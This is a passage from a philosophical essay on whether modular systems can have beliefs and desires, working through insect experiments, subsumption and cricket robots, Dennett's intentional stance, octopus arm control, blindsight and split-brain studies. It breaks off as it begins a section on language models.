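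Some experiments already seem to involve these abilities. Honeybees can learn that a smell predicts a reward when it reaches one antenna but not when it reaches the other, so they have to suppress a response they would otherwise make. They can also remember a sample for about five seconds and then choose the option that matches it. After long training, bumblebees that have learned a rule about how objects relate switch to a simpler strategy of repeating whatever worked last time.

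Baran and colleagues predict that if insects have executive control, it should develop with age, adapt to changing conditions, and involve a trade-off between speed and accuracy. They think fixed reflexes would not produce this pattern, but they admit that specialised routines can also produce behaviour that looks flexible. A specialised system that learns could probably meet all three predictions. For example, a bee that takes longer to compare two smells may make fewer mistakes simply because she has sampled them for longer.

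A better test would be whether two unrelated tasks compete for the same control system. Experimenters could train bees to remember a colour and, separately, to withhold a response to a smell, then have them do both at once. If remembering the colour made the bees worse at withholding the response, but merely seeing the colour did not, the two tasks would probably depend on something shared. If the bees withheld the response equally well whether or not they were remembering the colour, that would favour separate modules, provided the tasks were hard enough to strain a shared system.

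## Robots built in layers and the intentional stance

It is hard to say whether an insect combines beliefs with desires, partly because biologists know so little about how its brain works. *Insect-Inspired Robots* (Manoonpong, Patanè et al., 2021) reports that it is often unclear what coordinates an insect's separate control systems. Engineers, however, know the whole mechanism of the robots they build. If a robot looks as if it wants something, we can find out exactly what produces that appearance and ask whether the word "want" still describes anything.

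### How Genghis walks

In the late 1980s Rodney Brooks and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a six-legged robot called Genghis. Each leg has one motor to raise and lower it and another to swing it forwards and backwards. The controller consists of many small programs that run at the same time and send each other simple messages. Brooks added these programs in layers, getting each layer working on the robot before adding the next.

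1. The lowest layer makes the robot stand by holding its legs in position.
2. The next layer makes it walk. One program lifts the legs in a repeating order, and any leg that is in the air swings forward and comes down. Another program adds up how far forward or back all the legs are, and moves the legs on the ground to bring the total back to zero. If one leg swings 25 degrees forward, for example, the other five each push 5 degrees back, which moves the body forward.
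3. Further layers deal with rough ground, for example by lifting a leg higher after it hits something.
4. The top layers use heat sensors. They block the walking signal until something warm moves nearby. They then shorten the backward push of the legs on that side, so the robot turns towards it.

This is a subsumption architecture. A higher layer can block or replace a message in a lower layer, which otherwise runs as before. If an engineer disconnected the top layers, Genghis would walk all the time.

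No program in Genghis represents a person or the goal of catching one, though someone who passed the robot might say that it had been waiting for her and was now chasing her. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Brooks argued that such a robot needs no internal model of the world because it can keep sensing the world itself. He thought that only an observer credits it with a central purpose. He later complained that critics had misread him. A historical review, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes him as allowing partial models of the world but rejecting explicit representations of goals. So on Brooks's account, his robots may have something like beliefs but nothing like desires.

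The upper layers in a subsumption design interfere with the inner workings of the lower ones, so the layers are not sealed modules. Engineers who tried the design found that a small change to a low layer could force them to redesign the whole controller. But the messages between layers mostly override or adjust a movement. They don't provide the kind of integration that the argument from modularity requires, in which one layer gets information from another and can use it for its own purposes.

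### A robot that seems to choose a singer

Female crickets find a mate by walking towards a male's song. A female seems to need to recognise the song of her own species, locate it, and choose a male if several are singing. Barbara Webb built robots that appear to do all three with a very simple mechanism. Her web page *Phonotaxis in crickets and robots* (phonotaxis is movement guided by sound) describes the first, made from Lego, and a later one that could respond to real cricket songs.

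In *Phonotaxis in Crickets and Robots*, Webb and Harrison describe a version with only four simulated neurons: an auditory neuron and a motor neuron on each side. The ear nearer the song produces a stronger signal, so the auditory neuron on that side reaches its threshold sooner. If the threshold is 100 units and the signal adds 10 units per millisecond on the left and 8 on the right, the left neuron fires after 10 milliseconds and the right one after 12.5. Whichever fires first signals the motor neuron on its side, which turns the robot that way once it has received enough signals.

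The timing also makes the robot ignore the wrong songs. Suppose each syllable adds 1 unit to the motor neuron, half of what it holds leaks away every 30 milliseconds, and it needs 1.6 units to fire. With a syllable every 30 milliseconds, it reaches 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, so the robot turns on the third syllable. With a syllable every 60 milliseconds, only a quarter is left when the next one arrives, so the neuron never gets much above 1.3 and doesn't fire. If the syllables come too quickly, they run together and the auditory neuron cannot signal each one. So the robot approaches only songs with roughly the right rhythm, although no part of it identifies the song before another part triggers the approach.

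Webb and Scutt (2000), in *A simple latency-dependent spiking-neuron model of cricket phonotaxis*, report that the robot behaved much like a cricket in every test except one that used a split song. They also found that parts of the circuit looked like "recognition neurons", cells that seem to identify the song. A biologist who recorded from such cells in a cricket might therefore conclude she had found a separate recogniser, even if the cricket worked like the robot.

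The robot can also look as if it prefers one singer. When Webb and Reeve, in *Robot models of cricket auditory behaviour*, played it two songs at different pitches, it was more likely to approach the one at 4.7 kilohertz. It has no mechanism for filtering sounds by pitch or for choosing between them. Its artificial ears compare sound that arrives directly with a delayed copy, and how well this comparison indicates direction depends on the pitch. The robot seems to approach the song it can locate best.

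Some of the robots also have a visual reflex that keeps them on course by turning them against any apparent rotation of the scene. Reeve (2005) reports that this helped them reach a song even when the experimenters disturbed their motors. But the two systems can conflict. When the robot turns towards a song, the scene seems to rotate the other way, and the visual reflex would turn the robot back. One proposal was to add the two turning signals together. Webb and Reeve compared this with a mechanism that had already worked on a robot, in which the response to sound inhibits the visual reflex. With inhibition, two systems can share one body with only a stop signal passing between them.

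Webb (2000), in *What does robotics offer animal behavior*, asks what biologists learn from such machines beyond their resemblance to animals. The cricket robot shows that a simple mechanism is enough to produce most of this behaviour, but not that crickets use it.

### Does the mechanism leave anything out?

On an eliminative reading of these robots, beliefs and desires add nothing to the explanation once we know about the layers or the four neurons, so the robots don't have any. The cricket robot does seem to lack beliefs and desires, but knowing how it works can't be the whole reason to think so. If it were, a complete neuroscience would also show that people have no beliefs. A better reason is that the robot's apparent preference is a side effect of its ears, and nothing else in the robot can use it. For example, if a predator were sitting near the singer the robot usually approaches,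 the robot could not learn to avoid that singer.

Brooks thought that most human activity also works without representations of the usual symbolic kind. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, takes the claim to cover 97 percent of human activity and disputes it. He thinks the important question is which activities need concepts. On his account, a creature with a concept can pick out what different situations have in common and can combine the concept with others, including in thoughts about situations that don't exist. This ability is close to what the generality constraint requires.

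Kirsh grants that robots can do a lot without concepts. He imagines an artificial insect that eats sugar and has to escape from slow predators. If its designer has wired in which behaviours override others, it will feed, wander and flee at the right times, as if it were choosing between goals. People do some things in a similar way. In a jigsaw puzzle, a piece that fits now will never cause trouble later, so the player has to look carefully but needn't plan.

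Making tea for guests is different. The host has to bring enough cups for everyone, and to arrange them on the tray so that they will stay there on the way to the parlour. Kirsh lists five kinds of activity for which what one perceives at the moment is not enough:

- predicting what other agents will do
- preparing for events that are out of range of the senses
- understanding a situation from an objective point of view, as in following advice or a new recipe
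- solving problems, such as making room for a pot in a full refrigerator
- creative activities, such as much of speech and music

The list shows that these activities need information the senses do not currently provide, but this information need not take the form of concepts. A desert ant's home vector guides it to a nest it cannot see, and the ant may be unable to use the vector in any other thought. Much of what insects do probably falls between reacting to the present situation and having concepts.

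Kirsh's argument about desires is more useful. He describes a robot that opens a refrigerator and takes whatever satisfies its strongest need, so that it drinks if it is more thirsty than hungry. This works for a creature with a few simple needs. But a person may skip an unappealing breakfast because she is having a five-course lunch, and her choice may also depend on taste, comfort and her diet. Kirsh doubts that any fixed ranking could handle this. He thinks a creature with many desires needs to represent them separately to weigh them against one another. If he is right, desires are worth having only when a creature has enough of them to conflict in complicated ways, and Genghis and the cricket robot have far too few.

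### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett answers the eliminative reading differently. We take the intentional stance towards a system when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Aguilera Dreyse quotes Dennett's definition of an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict in this way. The definition does not require a separate inner state for each belief.

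In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argues that a pattern is objectively there if it allows a shorter description than a list of every detail, even if the short description has some exceptions. By this standard, beliefs need not exist only in an observer's interpretation. For example, a row of 1,000 squares might alternate between black and white, except for ten mistakes. Listing every square takes 1,000 bits, one for each. We could instead state the rule and list the positions of the mistakes. Ten bits are enough to specify any position in the row, so the ten mistakes take 100 bits, plus a few more for the rule. With a hundred mistakes, the positions alone would take 1,000 bits, so this method would save nothing.

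Such a pattern doesn't disappear when we learn the mechanism behind it. In an earlier essay, "True Believers", Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he places an order. But if they never thought of him as wanting to buy shares, they would not see that he could have placed the same order in many other ways, with the same effect on the market.

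Carruthers's example of the thermostat that "wants" a warm room suggests that prediction is too low a standard. Dennett can reply that we gain nothing by describing the thermostat this way, since "the heating comes on below 20 degrees" is just as short and predicts just as well.

Dennett can also accept the thermostat as the simplest case on a continuum. The same switch could control the water level in a tank, so there is little reason to say its states are about warmth in particular. If we gave the thermostat more ways to detect cold and respond to it, such as closing a window or ordering fuel, fewer interpretations of its states would fit. He thinks it would not suddenly acquire beliefs at any point along the way.

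His first reply also helps us compare robots, as long as we compare the agent-level description with the simplest alternative. "It walks towards warm things that move" is much shorter than a list of everything Genghis's legs do, but it doesn't mention beliefs or desires. Mentioning them simplifies the description only when the same information can serve many goals. Suppose an animal knows about ten places and has five goals, and each goal can change what it does about each place. We could describe it with fifty separate rules, or with ten beliefs, five desires and one rule for combining them. Beliefs and desires don't simplify the description of Genghis in this way, but they might simplify a bee's. Carruthers also appeals to simplicity when he argues that separate modules would have to duplicate the bee's navigation. But Dennett needs only the pattern in what the bee does, whereas Carruthers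 also requires separate states inside her that produce it.

Aguilera Dreyse objects that the intentional stance assumes animals are close to optimal. If a wasp flies off in odd directions and never gets home, he says, on this assumption we would have to stop crediting her with a navigation system, when it is more natural to say she got lost. Dennett could reply that she has a false belief about where her nest is, since he allows us to ascribe misinformation as well as information. But ascribing a false belief doesn't predict which mistake she will make. To predict that ants on stilts will run past their nest, and by how far, we need to know that they measure distance by their steps. A purely agent-level description tends to predict an animal's successes better than its mistakes.

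### A robot that tests its movements first

Genghis's designers had to decide in advance how it would respond to each situation. Cruse and Schilling's *Mental States as Emergent Properties* describes a controller for a six-legged robot that can look for a solution its designers did not specify. The controller builds on Walknet, a network based on experiments with stick insects, and includes the navigation network that Cruse developed with Wehner. In Walknet, each leg has its own controller, which switches between swinging the leg forward and pushing it back, depending on the leg's position and whether it is touching the ground. Neighbouring leg controllers influence one another through a few connections.

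When the simulated robot walks fast, its legs settle into a tripod gait, in which three legs swing while the other three hold up the body. Nothing in the network specifies this gait. Cruse and Schilling call such properties emergent in a weak sense, because they follow from the parts and their interactions. But the gait is still a property of the whole robot. So we can't conclude that a robot has no beliefs just because none appears in a list of its parts.

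They add a model of the robot's body to this distributed control. The robot can move in 22 independent ways, three for each leg and four between the segments of its body. Only six numbers are needed to specify the body's position and orientation, so many combinations of joint movements could produce the same body movement. The model works like a puppet to produce one of them. The controller pulls the puppet's head in the direction of travel, the puppet's legs follow as their joints allow, and the robot's joints copy the puppet's.

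The model can also predict what a movement would do. Suppose the right hind leg has pushed as far back as it can while all the other legs are well forward. If the robot lifts that leg, it will fall over backwards. When a sensor detects the problem, another network randomly picks a movement that isn't part of what the robot is currently doing. It might pick a backward step with the right middle leg, which the robot normally takes only when walking backwards. A switch then disconnects the real legs and sends the commands to the model. The robot takes the step only if it works in the model, and stores the solution if it also works in reality.

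Cruse and Schilling count this as cognition, which they define as the ability to plan ahead. They also claim that emotions, attention, intention, volition and some aspects of consciousness can be observed in the network. For example, they argue that it has part of what philosophers call access consciousness, because it can use a movement outside its usual context. But they don't insist on attributing these states to the robot, and only ask how far it has the properties by which people define them. They set aside the question of why any physical system has subjective experience. They think insects most probably can't test movements in this way.

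The added model brings this robot much closer than Genghis or the cricket robot to having a belief and a desire that together explain an action. Genghis responds to what it senses, whereas this robot can select a movement because of what the movement would lead to. It may avoid a certain step, for example, because the model predicted a fall. It also uses the same information about its body to control its joints, correct faulty sensor readings and test new movements.

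To test whether the prediction guides the robot's steps, an engineer could shorten the robot's middle leg without changing the model. If it does, the robot should sometimes fall over after taking a step that is safe in the model. Ants on stilts make a similar mistake, so the mistake alone would not show that the robot plans. Showing that would also require evidence that the robot rejects other movements without making them.

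But this planning is very limited. The robot is trying to keep walking without falling, and has no other desires to weigh against that. It finds candidate movements at random, and its model covers its own body but very little of the world around it. It still seems reasonable to say that the robot takes a backward step to stay upright. The network is much weaker evidence for the claims about emotion and consciousness, since a system could test movements this way without feeling anything.

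### The Mars rover objection

Aguilera Dreyse would probably say that the robot is still only computing. He argues that a machine without a mind could meet the conditions that several philosophers set for having one. The rovers on Mars, for example, seem to have the belief-desire architecture that Carruthers requires. They navigate, regulate their temperature and collect geological data, and they have to do much of this on their own because instructions from Earth take time to arrive. Since Aguilera Dreyse thinks the rovers clearly have no minds, he concludes that Carruthers's conditions are too weak.

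His argument is compatible with some machines having minds. He accepts that people have minds because their brains run the right kind of program, so he can't object to a design merely because engineers could build it.

A functionalist could deny that the rovers meet the conditions. Aguilera Dreyse says only that they appear to run "something like" the architecture that Carruthers describes. If people choose a rover's destination and it only finds a safe path there, it may have information that works like beliefs but no set of goals that compete to use it. The functionalist could then set a stricter condition for desires and still be a functionalist. Engineers gave the rover its goals, just as natural selection gave the wasp its goals, but their origin would not matter because on this view a desire depends on what a state does.

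Another option is to accept that a rover has a few simple beliefs. Perhaps this sounds absurd only because it is hard to imagine that a rover feels anything. Aguilera Dreyse can't rely on that intuition, since he has set consciousness aside. Carruthers thinks that philosophers' intuitions should generally give way when they conflict with science, and scientists often describe animals in terms of beliefs and desires. Aguilera Dreyse replies that the scientists may have overlooked the possibility of computation without a mind, and that some psychologists advise assuming as little as possible about what animals represent. These are fair reasons not to rely on how scientists talk, but they don't support the claim that a rover has no beliefs.

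Aguilera Dreyse's own reason for denying the rover a mind is that a mind requires integration across the whole agent. But if that requirement is used to rule out the rover, the rover can't also be independent evidence for the requirement. It's also not clear that a rover would fail it. Programs on one computer can share a memory more easily than an insect's brain regions can share what they store, although this matters only if the programs use one another's data. If engineers built a rover whose record of a steep slope affected its route, how much power it saved and which rocks it studied, a functionalist could reasonably say that it believed the slope was steep. Aguilera Dreyse would need a better reason to disagree than the fact that it was a machine of that kind.

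## Divided control in octopuses and human beings

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly as many as a dog, but most of them lie outside its brain. The philosopher Carls-Diamante (2022), in *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, puts about 350 million in the arms, 120 to 180 million in the lobes that process vision, and only 45 to 50 million in the central brain. That gives the arms 70 percent of the neurons, although the paper also gives their share as three-fifths. If the arms have 350 million, each has about 44 million, nearly as many as the central brain. Only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, the visual lobes and the arms.

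The octopus, with its divided control, seems to support the argument from modularity better than any insect does. But almost everyone agrees that people have beliefs, so if human brains also divide control among specialised parts, a defender of the argument has to explain why it doesn't apply to people.

### What an arm can do alone

For up to three hours after experimenters cut off an octopus's arm, its suckers still grasped whatever touched them. They gripped harder than they normally do on a living animal, which suggests that the brain usually restrains them. When the experimenters pricked a severed arm with a needle, the skin flinched, and the whole arm drew away and bent in a way that would bring its suckers to the needle.

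Electrical stimulation or a touch can make an isolated arm move almost exactly as it would on an intact octopus. The arm therefore seems to contain the detailed instructions for a movement, while the brain determines when it starts. Consistent with this, when experimenters stimulated the brain's highest motor centres, several arms made the same movement at once, and the experimenters could not make one particular arm move on its own. They also found no point-by-point map of the body in these centres.

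Some information in the arms also seems not to reach the brain. According to *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus*, the zoologist Martin Wells found that octopuses could not learn to tell objects apart by weight. An arm presumably has to pull harder on a heavier object, so something in the arm must respond to the weight. But the octopus apparently cannot use this information to decide which object to take. This is close to Fodor's idea of a module whose workings are closed to the rest of the mind.

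### Mazes for one arm

Experiments on severed arms show what an arm can do without the brain, but not how the two work together. Tamar Gutnick and her colleagues built mazes to study this. One, described in *Octopus vulgaris uses visual information to determine the location of its arm* (2011), had three compartments, one of them visually marked. An octopus could learn to guide a single arm to the marked compartment. What an octopus sees can therefore affect where one of its arms goes, which the stimulation experiments had made doubtful. But the experiment did not show that the octopus also used what the arm itself sensed.

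The group tested that in *Use of Peripheral Sensory Information for Central Nervous Control of Arm Movement* (2020). *Do octopuses’ arms have a mind of their own?*, an account by OIST, the Okinawa research institute where Gutnick had worked, describes the two experiments. In one, six octopuses each put an arm into an opaque Y-shaped tube. Both branches contained food, but a net blocked the food on the wrong side. Five of the six learned which way to go. They pushed the arm quickly down one branch rather than feeling their way through the maze.

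In the other experiment, one branch was rough and the other smooth, and the correct texture could be on either side. Five of six other octopuses learned to choose by texture. These animals moved more slowly. They first felt the wall of a branch, then either continued or tried the other one.

Once an octopus had learned either task, it could also do it with arms it had not used before. Gutnick concludes that the brain does the learning and then makes the result available to every arm. This is probably right, but the transfer does not prove it. A ring of nerve fibres at the base of the arms also connects them to one another, so what one arm had learned might have reached the others through the ring. The 2011 experiment makes the route through the brain more plausible, since the octopus needed its visual system to find a visual mark.

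The brain therefore seems to receive information about the direction an arm has moved and the texture it has touched, but not about the weight of what it holds. In desert ants and fruit flies, some kinds of information also travel further than others. An octopus can use what one arm has felt to choose what another arm will do to get food, which is more than we would expect from studying severed arms.

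### One octopus or several

Gutnick says that an octopus has "one brain and eight very clever arms", rather than nine brains. Much of its behaviour fits this description. It hunts for hours and uses landmarks to return to its den. It can perform a task using one eye after learning it with the other, though less well. It is less likely to treat its own severed arm as food than an arm from another octopus. *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* reports that octopuses often used three to five arms inside a dome to find and handle a hidden object, while the other arms held on to the outside.

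The biologist Frank Grasso suggested instead that the octopus has two brains, the central one and the network that the arms form together. Carls-Diamante raises the possibility that each arm has its own simple consciousness, an awareness of what touches it without any reflection on that awareness. An intact octopus might then have eight fields of experience in addition to the one its brain produces, or all of them might merge into one.

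Part of the case for conscious arms comes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who proposes that sensing and acting mark the boundaries of a mind. A severed arm does both, but so do a headless fly and a person's spinal cord, and the criterion would be very broad if it counted all of these as minds. Godfrey-Smith himself treats the intact octopus as a coherent agent.

Carls-Diamante also draws on the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella's theory that conscious states help to settle conflicts over what the body's muscles should do. An octopus has eight flexible arms that could easily get in one another's way, so it might need consciousness even more than we do. But a conflict between two arms has to be settled somewhere that receives information from both, so Morsella's theory seems to support consciousness in the brain, or in the network that joins the arms, more than in each arm separately.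 Carls-Diamante calls the proposal speculative and accepts that evidence is growing for a single field of experience in the intact animal.

There may also be no whole number of subjects. Suppose an octopus sees a crab while one arm feels a rock and another feels a shell. Its sight of the crab might belong to one experience with the feel of the rock and to another with the feel of the shell, although no experience includes both the rock and the shell. Philosophers call this partial unity. It is hard to imagine what it would be like, because when we imagine several experiences, we imagine having them together. That may be a limit on our imagination, and it doesn't show that such an animal is impossible.

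In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (2020), Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton treat unity as a matter of degree. They compare animals on unity and four other dimensions: the richness of perception, the richness of feelings such as pleasure and pain, the integration of experience over time, and self-awareness. An octopus could therefore have rich perception and low unity, and there would be no single scale for ranking its consciousness against a crow's.

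This describes the octopus better than a choice between one mind and nine. But experiments can only measure unity indirectly, by testing whether what one part of the animal senses affects what the other parts do. The maze experiments show that information from different arms is combined, which doesn't establish that octopuses feel anything.

### Blindsight

People can also act on information they cannot report. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues described a patient known as DB, who had lost most of the left half of his visual field after surgeons removed part of his visual cortex. DB said he saw nothing there, but when the experimenters asked him to guess, he could point to a light quite accurately and tell an X from an O. Weiskrantz called this blindsight. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a man whose visual cortex had been destroyed by strokes on both sides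 of his brain. He walked down a cluttered corridor without a cane and avoided everything in his way.

DB's brain had information about the X, but it would be odd to say that he believed an X was there. He would not have said that one was there or drawn any conclusion from it, and he used the information only when someone asked him to guess. Aguilera Dreyse thinks that throughout an insect, information guides movements without becoming available to the whole agent, and he could fairly cite DB as a human example.

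The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that blindsight patients like DB may instead have very poor conscious vision, which they are reluctant to call seeing. If he is right, some of the visual information does reach their judgement, but too faintly for them to trust it.

Even on the usual reading, we notice the gap in DB's case because he has so many other beliefs, including that he is blind on his left. Blindsight shows that some information guides action without being belief. It does not settle whether all of an animal's actions could depend on such information, or whether a bee's do.

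### Split brains

The corpus callosum is a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres that connects the two hemispheres of the brain. Surgeons occasionally cut it to treat severe epilepsy. Each hemisphere controls the hand on the opposite side of the body and receives what the eyes see on that side. In most people the left hemisphere also controls speech.

The neuroscientist Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga began testing people after this operation in the 1960s. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) describes a typical result. A patient with her eyes closed can name a comb she is holding in her right hand. If she holds it in her left hand, she can't name it, but she combs her hair when asked to use it. In another experiment, a patient saw the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. He said he had seen only "dog", but he drew a fire with his left hand.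 Neither hemisphere combined the words into "hot dog".

Sperry had already operated on animals and concluded that each separated hemisphere had an "independent mental sphere", with its own perception, learning and memory. Many people drew the same conclusion about the human patients.

Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, challenged it. They tested two patients with a completely severed corpus callosum. As expected, these patients could not compare something on their left with something on their right. But they could report that something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and could often say what and where it was. They did about equally well whether they answered with the left hand, with the right hand or in words. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had divided the patients' perception but left a single conscious agent.

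Gazzaniga and the neurologist Lukas Volz thought cross-cueing could explain these results. One hemisphere might make a small movement, such as shifting the eyes or tensing a muscle, and the other might detect it and work out what to answer. The hemispheres would then cooperate through their shared body without forming one agent.

Newer patients have not shown the unity that Pinto and colleagues found. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three people in Germany with a completely severed corpus callosum (NR, TJ and LJ). They also tested BT, whose surgeon had stopped early because of a problem with an artery and left about a centimetre of fibres at the back. For each task, the researchers compared trials that needed only one hemisphere with trials that needed information to cross between hemispheres. The table gives the number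 of correct answers.

| Task | Hemispheres needed | BT (partly cut) | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers the experimenter is holding up | One | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| | Both | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | Not tested |
| Show which finger the experimenter touched | One | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| | Both | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
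| Name an object by touch | One | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| | Both | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

TJ had only one trial of naming an object in her left hand because she insisted that she felt nothing there. Yet when the experimenters touched that hand, she could show them where with her left thumb. When she had to copy patterns with coloured blocks, she failed with her right hand and said that something was wrong with her vision. She then made most of the patterns quickly with her left hand.

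Some of these results rest on very few trials. NR named three of the five objects in his left hand. Bekir and colleagues count this as no better than chance, but one more correct answer would have put him above it. He also copied all the block patterns with both hands, perhaps because he had practised similar tasks in rehabilitation. TJ's results for touch are much harder to dismiss.

The remaining disagreement may come partly from differences between patients. The Cognitive Neuroscience Society's symposium programme, *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), includes abstracts from both sides. Edward de Haan, who worked with Pinto, reports that their patients did equally well with either hand or in words, even when they were confident of their answers. Michael Miller, who worked with Bekir, reports that some of the German patients did a computer version of Pinto's task with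 eye tracking and showed no sign of unified control. Repeating the task is the right way to test Pinto's claim, but one group's results cannot show how the other group's patients performed.

### A centimetre of fibres

Bekir and colleagues expected BT to pass the visual tests and fail those involving touch, because the fibres he has left normally carry visual information, but he passed them all. Santander and colleagues (2025) scanned his brain for *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* and found that activity in the two hemispheres was as well coordinated as in people with an intact corpus callosum.

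BT had his first tests almost six years after his operation, whereas the other patients had theirs between six months and three years after surgery, so his brain may have had more time to find new routes. Time alone probably doesn't explain his results, since some of Gazzaniga's patients with a complete cut still had divided responses decades later. But earlier patients with a similar remnant failed some tests within months of surgery, so BT may have needed both the remaining fibres and the extra time. Bekir and colleagues also suggest that below some threshold, too few fibres remain for the brain to reorganise.

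The neuroscientist Christof Koch interprets these cases using integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. He infers that as a surgeon cuts through the corpus callosum, severing a few more fibres must at some point turn one mind into two. The patients' behaviour is compatible with this, but also with a gradual loss of unity that simple bedside tests are too coarse to detect.

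BT's case is a reason not to judge integration in octopuses and insects by the size of a connection. Researchers would have predicted his abilities wrongly from his brain scan alone. A narrow connection can be enough if it carries the right information. The 30,000 fibres between an octopus's brain, its visual lobes and its arms could therefore be enough, even though they seem very few for 500 million neurons.

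### Two minds and one person

TJ's right hemisphere responded to touches on her left hand while her left hemisphere denied feeling anything. It seems wrong to say either that TJ believed there was something in her hand or that she didn't. We could say that she had the information but could not use it in what she said, or that one of two thinkers in her head believed something was there.

The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter defends a version of the second answer in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* (2018). She argues that a split-brain patient has two minds, one for each hemisphere, with their own experiences, thoughts and intentions. But she thinks the patient is still one person, because being a person depends on a certain kind of self-consciousness and neither mind thinks of itself as one of two. A patient who says "I" means the whole human being, and the mind of the silent hemisphere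 identifies with the same human being.

This explains why life after the operation is usually ordinary. The two minds share a body, a past and most of their plans, and they seldom disagree. Pinto and colleagues would say these are reasons to count only one mind. On either view, the patient still has beliefs. She knows her name, where she lives and why she is in hospital, and both hemispheres may have some of this information. The operation does make it unclear who holds certain beliefs, such as those about an object in her left hand.

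This is awkward for the view that beliefs require integration across the *whole* system, because TJ lacks that. A defender could reply that each of her hemispheres is still highly integrated. But then the requirement is only that some large part of the system be integrated, and a bee might meet it within its navigation system. The requirement would then no longer rule out Hurley's islands of practical rationality.

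### The argument from parity

Split-brain patients are rare, but specialised subsystems are common in human beings. Brain damage can take away a person's ability to recognise faces, see colours or see movement while leaving her other abilities largely intact, which suggests that these abilities depend on separate mechanisms. The argument from parity starts from the premise that human beings resemble other animals in having such subsystems.

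1. Much of what people do depends on specialised subsystems that share little information.
2. If such an organisation ruled out beliefs, people would have no beliefs.
3. People do have beliefs.
4. Therefore such an organisation does not rule out beliefs.

The argument is a particular challenge for Aguilera Dreyse, because he models his judgments of other agents on psychological explanations of human behaviour. If his test excluded human beings, we would have to reject it.

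In *Rethinking cognitive architecture*, Bechtel (2023) gives further reason to think that human brains have no central controller. He describes the vertebrate brain as a network of very different processors, none of them in charge. The hypothalamus monitors the body's needs, circuits in the spinal cord produce the rhythm of walking, and the basal ganglia select which action to perform. Cats without a cerebral cortex can still eat and choose between actions, at least in the safety of a laboratory.

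But Bechtel also stresses that these parts are closely connected. Cells in the hypothalamus that promote feeding also help wake the animal, and the brain's internal clock affects how well people reason at different times of day. So although his account is good evidence that a mind doesn't need a centre, it is poor evidence that a mind doesn't need integration.

The same problem limits the argument from parity. It refutes the view that having modules is enough to exclude beliefs, but not the view that modules exclude beliefs only when nothing brings their information together, unless nothing does so in human beings either.

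### Minds made of simpler parts

Homuncular functionalism explains how a mind could be made of parts that don't have minds. A homunculus is a little person in the head. If we explained how someone sees by saying that a homunculus watches a picture inside her brain, we would have to explain how the homunculus sees, and so on without end. Daniel Dennett argued in *Brainstorms* (1978) that this regress is harmless if each homunculus is less clever than the whole it belongs to. We can then divide each one into a team of simpler ones, until we reach parts so simple that a machine could do their jobs.

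William Lycan developed this view in *Consciousness* (1987). One of his illustrations is a system for recognising faces. One part determines whether a face is in profile or seen from the front, another turns the view into a code, and another searches a store of known faces for a match. None of these parts recognises anybody. We can explain each of them by what its own parts do, and so on down to individual nerve cells.

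On this view, we shouldn't expect to find the wasp's beliefs inside her landmark system or her path integrator, just as we wouldn't expect to find a person's beliefs inside one of their subsystems. But parts make up a mind only if they are organised in the right way. The people in a railway station are far cleverer than nerve cells, yet the crowd they form doesn't believe anything. Aguilera Dreyse could therefore accept homuncular functionalism and still maintain that the wasp's parts are not organised in the right way.

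### Denying that people have beliefs

The argument from parity also fails if people have no beliefs. Paul Churchland defended that position in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). He thought that our everyday theory of belief and desire had hardly improved since ancient Greece, that it explained little about sleep, learning or mental illness, and that it was unlikely to fit with a mature neuroscience. He expected a better theory to replace it.

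The brain's two hemispheres exchange information through the corpus callosum without using sentences, so Churchland suggested that engineers might one day build a similar connection between different people's brains. People connected this way could coordinate as closely as two hemispheres do, and might lose interest in stating what they believe.

Churchland's reasons have little to do with modules, and if they were right, neither the wasp nor the person watching her would have beliefs. A defender of the argument from modularity has to identify a difference between the wasp and the person.

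### What human modules feed into

The most obvious difference is that human modules pass their results to shared thought and speech. Many scientists explain this by a global workspace, a limited store whose contents go out to many specialised subsystems. A woman who sees rain can close the window, cancel a picnic, warn her neighbour or wonder whether the roof leaks. Blindsight and split brains are striking because some information fails to reach this shared thought and speech. The reply to the argument from parity is that no information in an insect is shared in this way.

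This reply cannot depend mainly on speech. TJ's right hemisphere could not describe the blocks, but it understood the task well enough to copy most of the patterns. A split-brain patient's left hand will use a comb that she cannot name. If we denied these hemispheres beliefs because they can't speak, we would also have to deny beliefs to babies and apes.

Shared thought is a better candidate, but it comes in degrees, and some insects have part of it. A bee can use one memory of a place both to fly there and to dance, and an *Ammophila* wasp's inspection of a larva affects her later hunting. These insects can do far less with one piece of information than the woman can do with the sight of rain, but more than the wasp building her bell does with the fact that her tower is now too low.

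## Language models and the agents built on them

A language model can use a single fact to answer a question, write a poem or plan a trip, so it seems to share information far more widely than a wasp does. But it is unclear what counts as the whole system. A wasp has one body, and nobody doubts that any beliefs it has belong to the wasp. The dispute about wasps is over how much information passes between the parts of that body.

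A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and calculates which tokens (words or parts of words) are likely to come next. A program picks one likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Training on huge amounts of text produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of writing. Developers then usually train it further to write as one character, a helpful assistant with a name such as Claude.

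### What the whole system is

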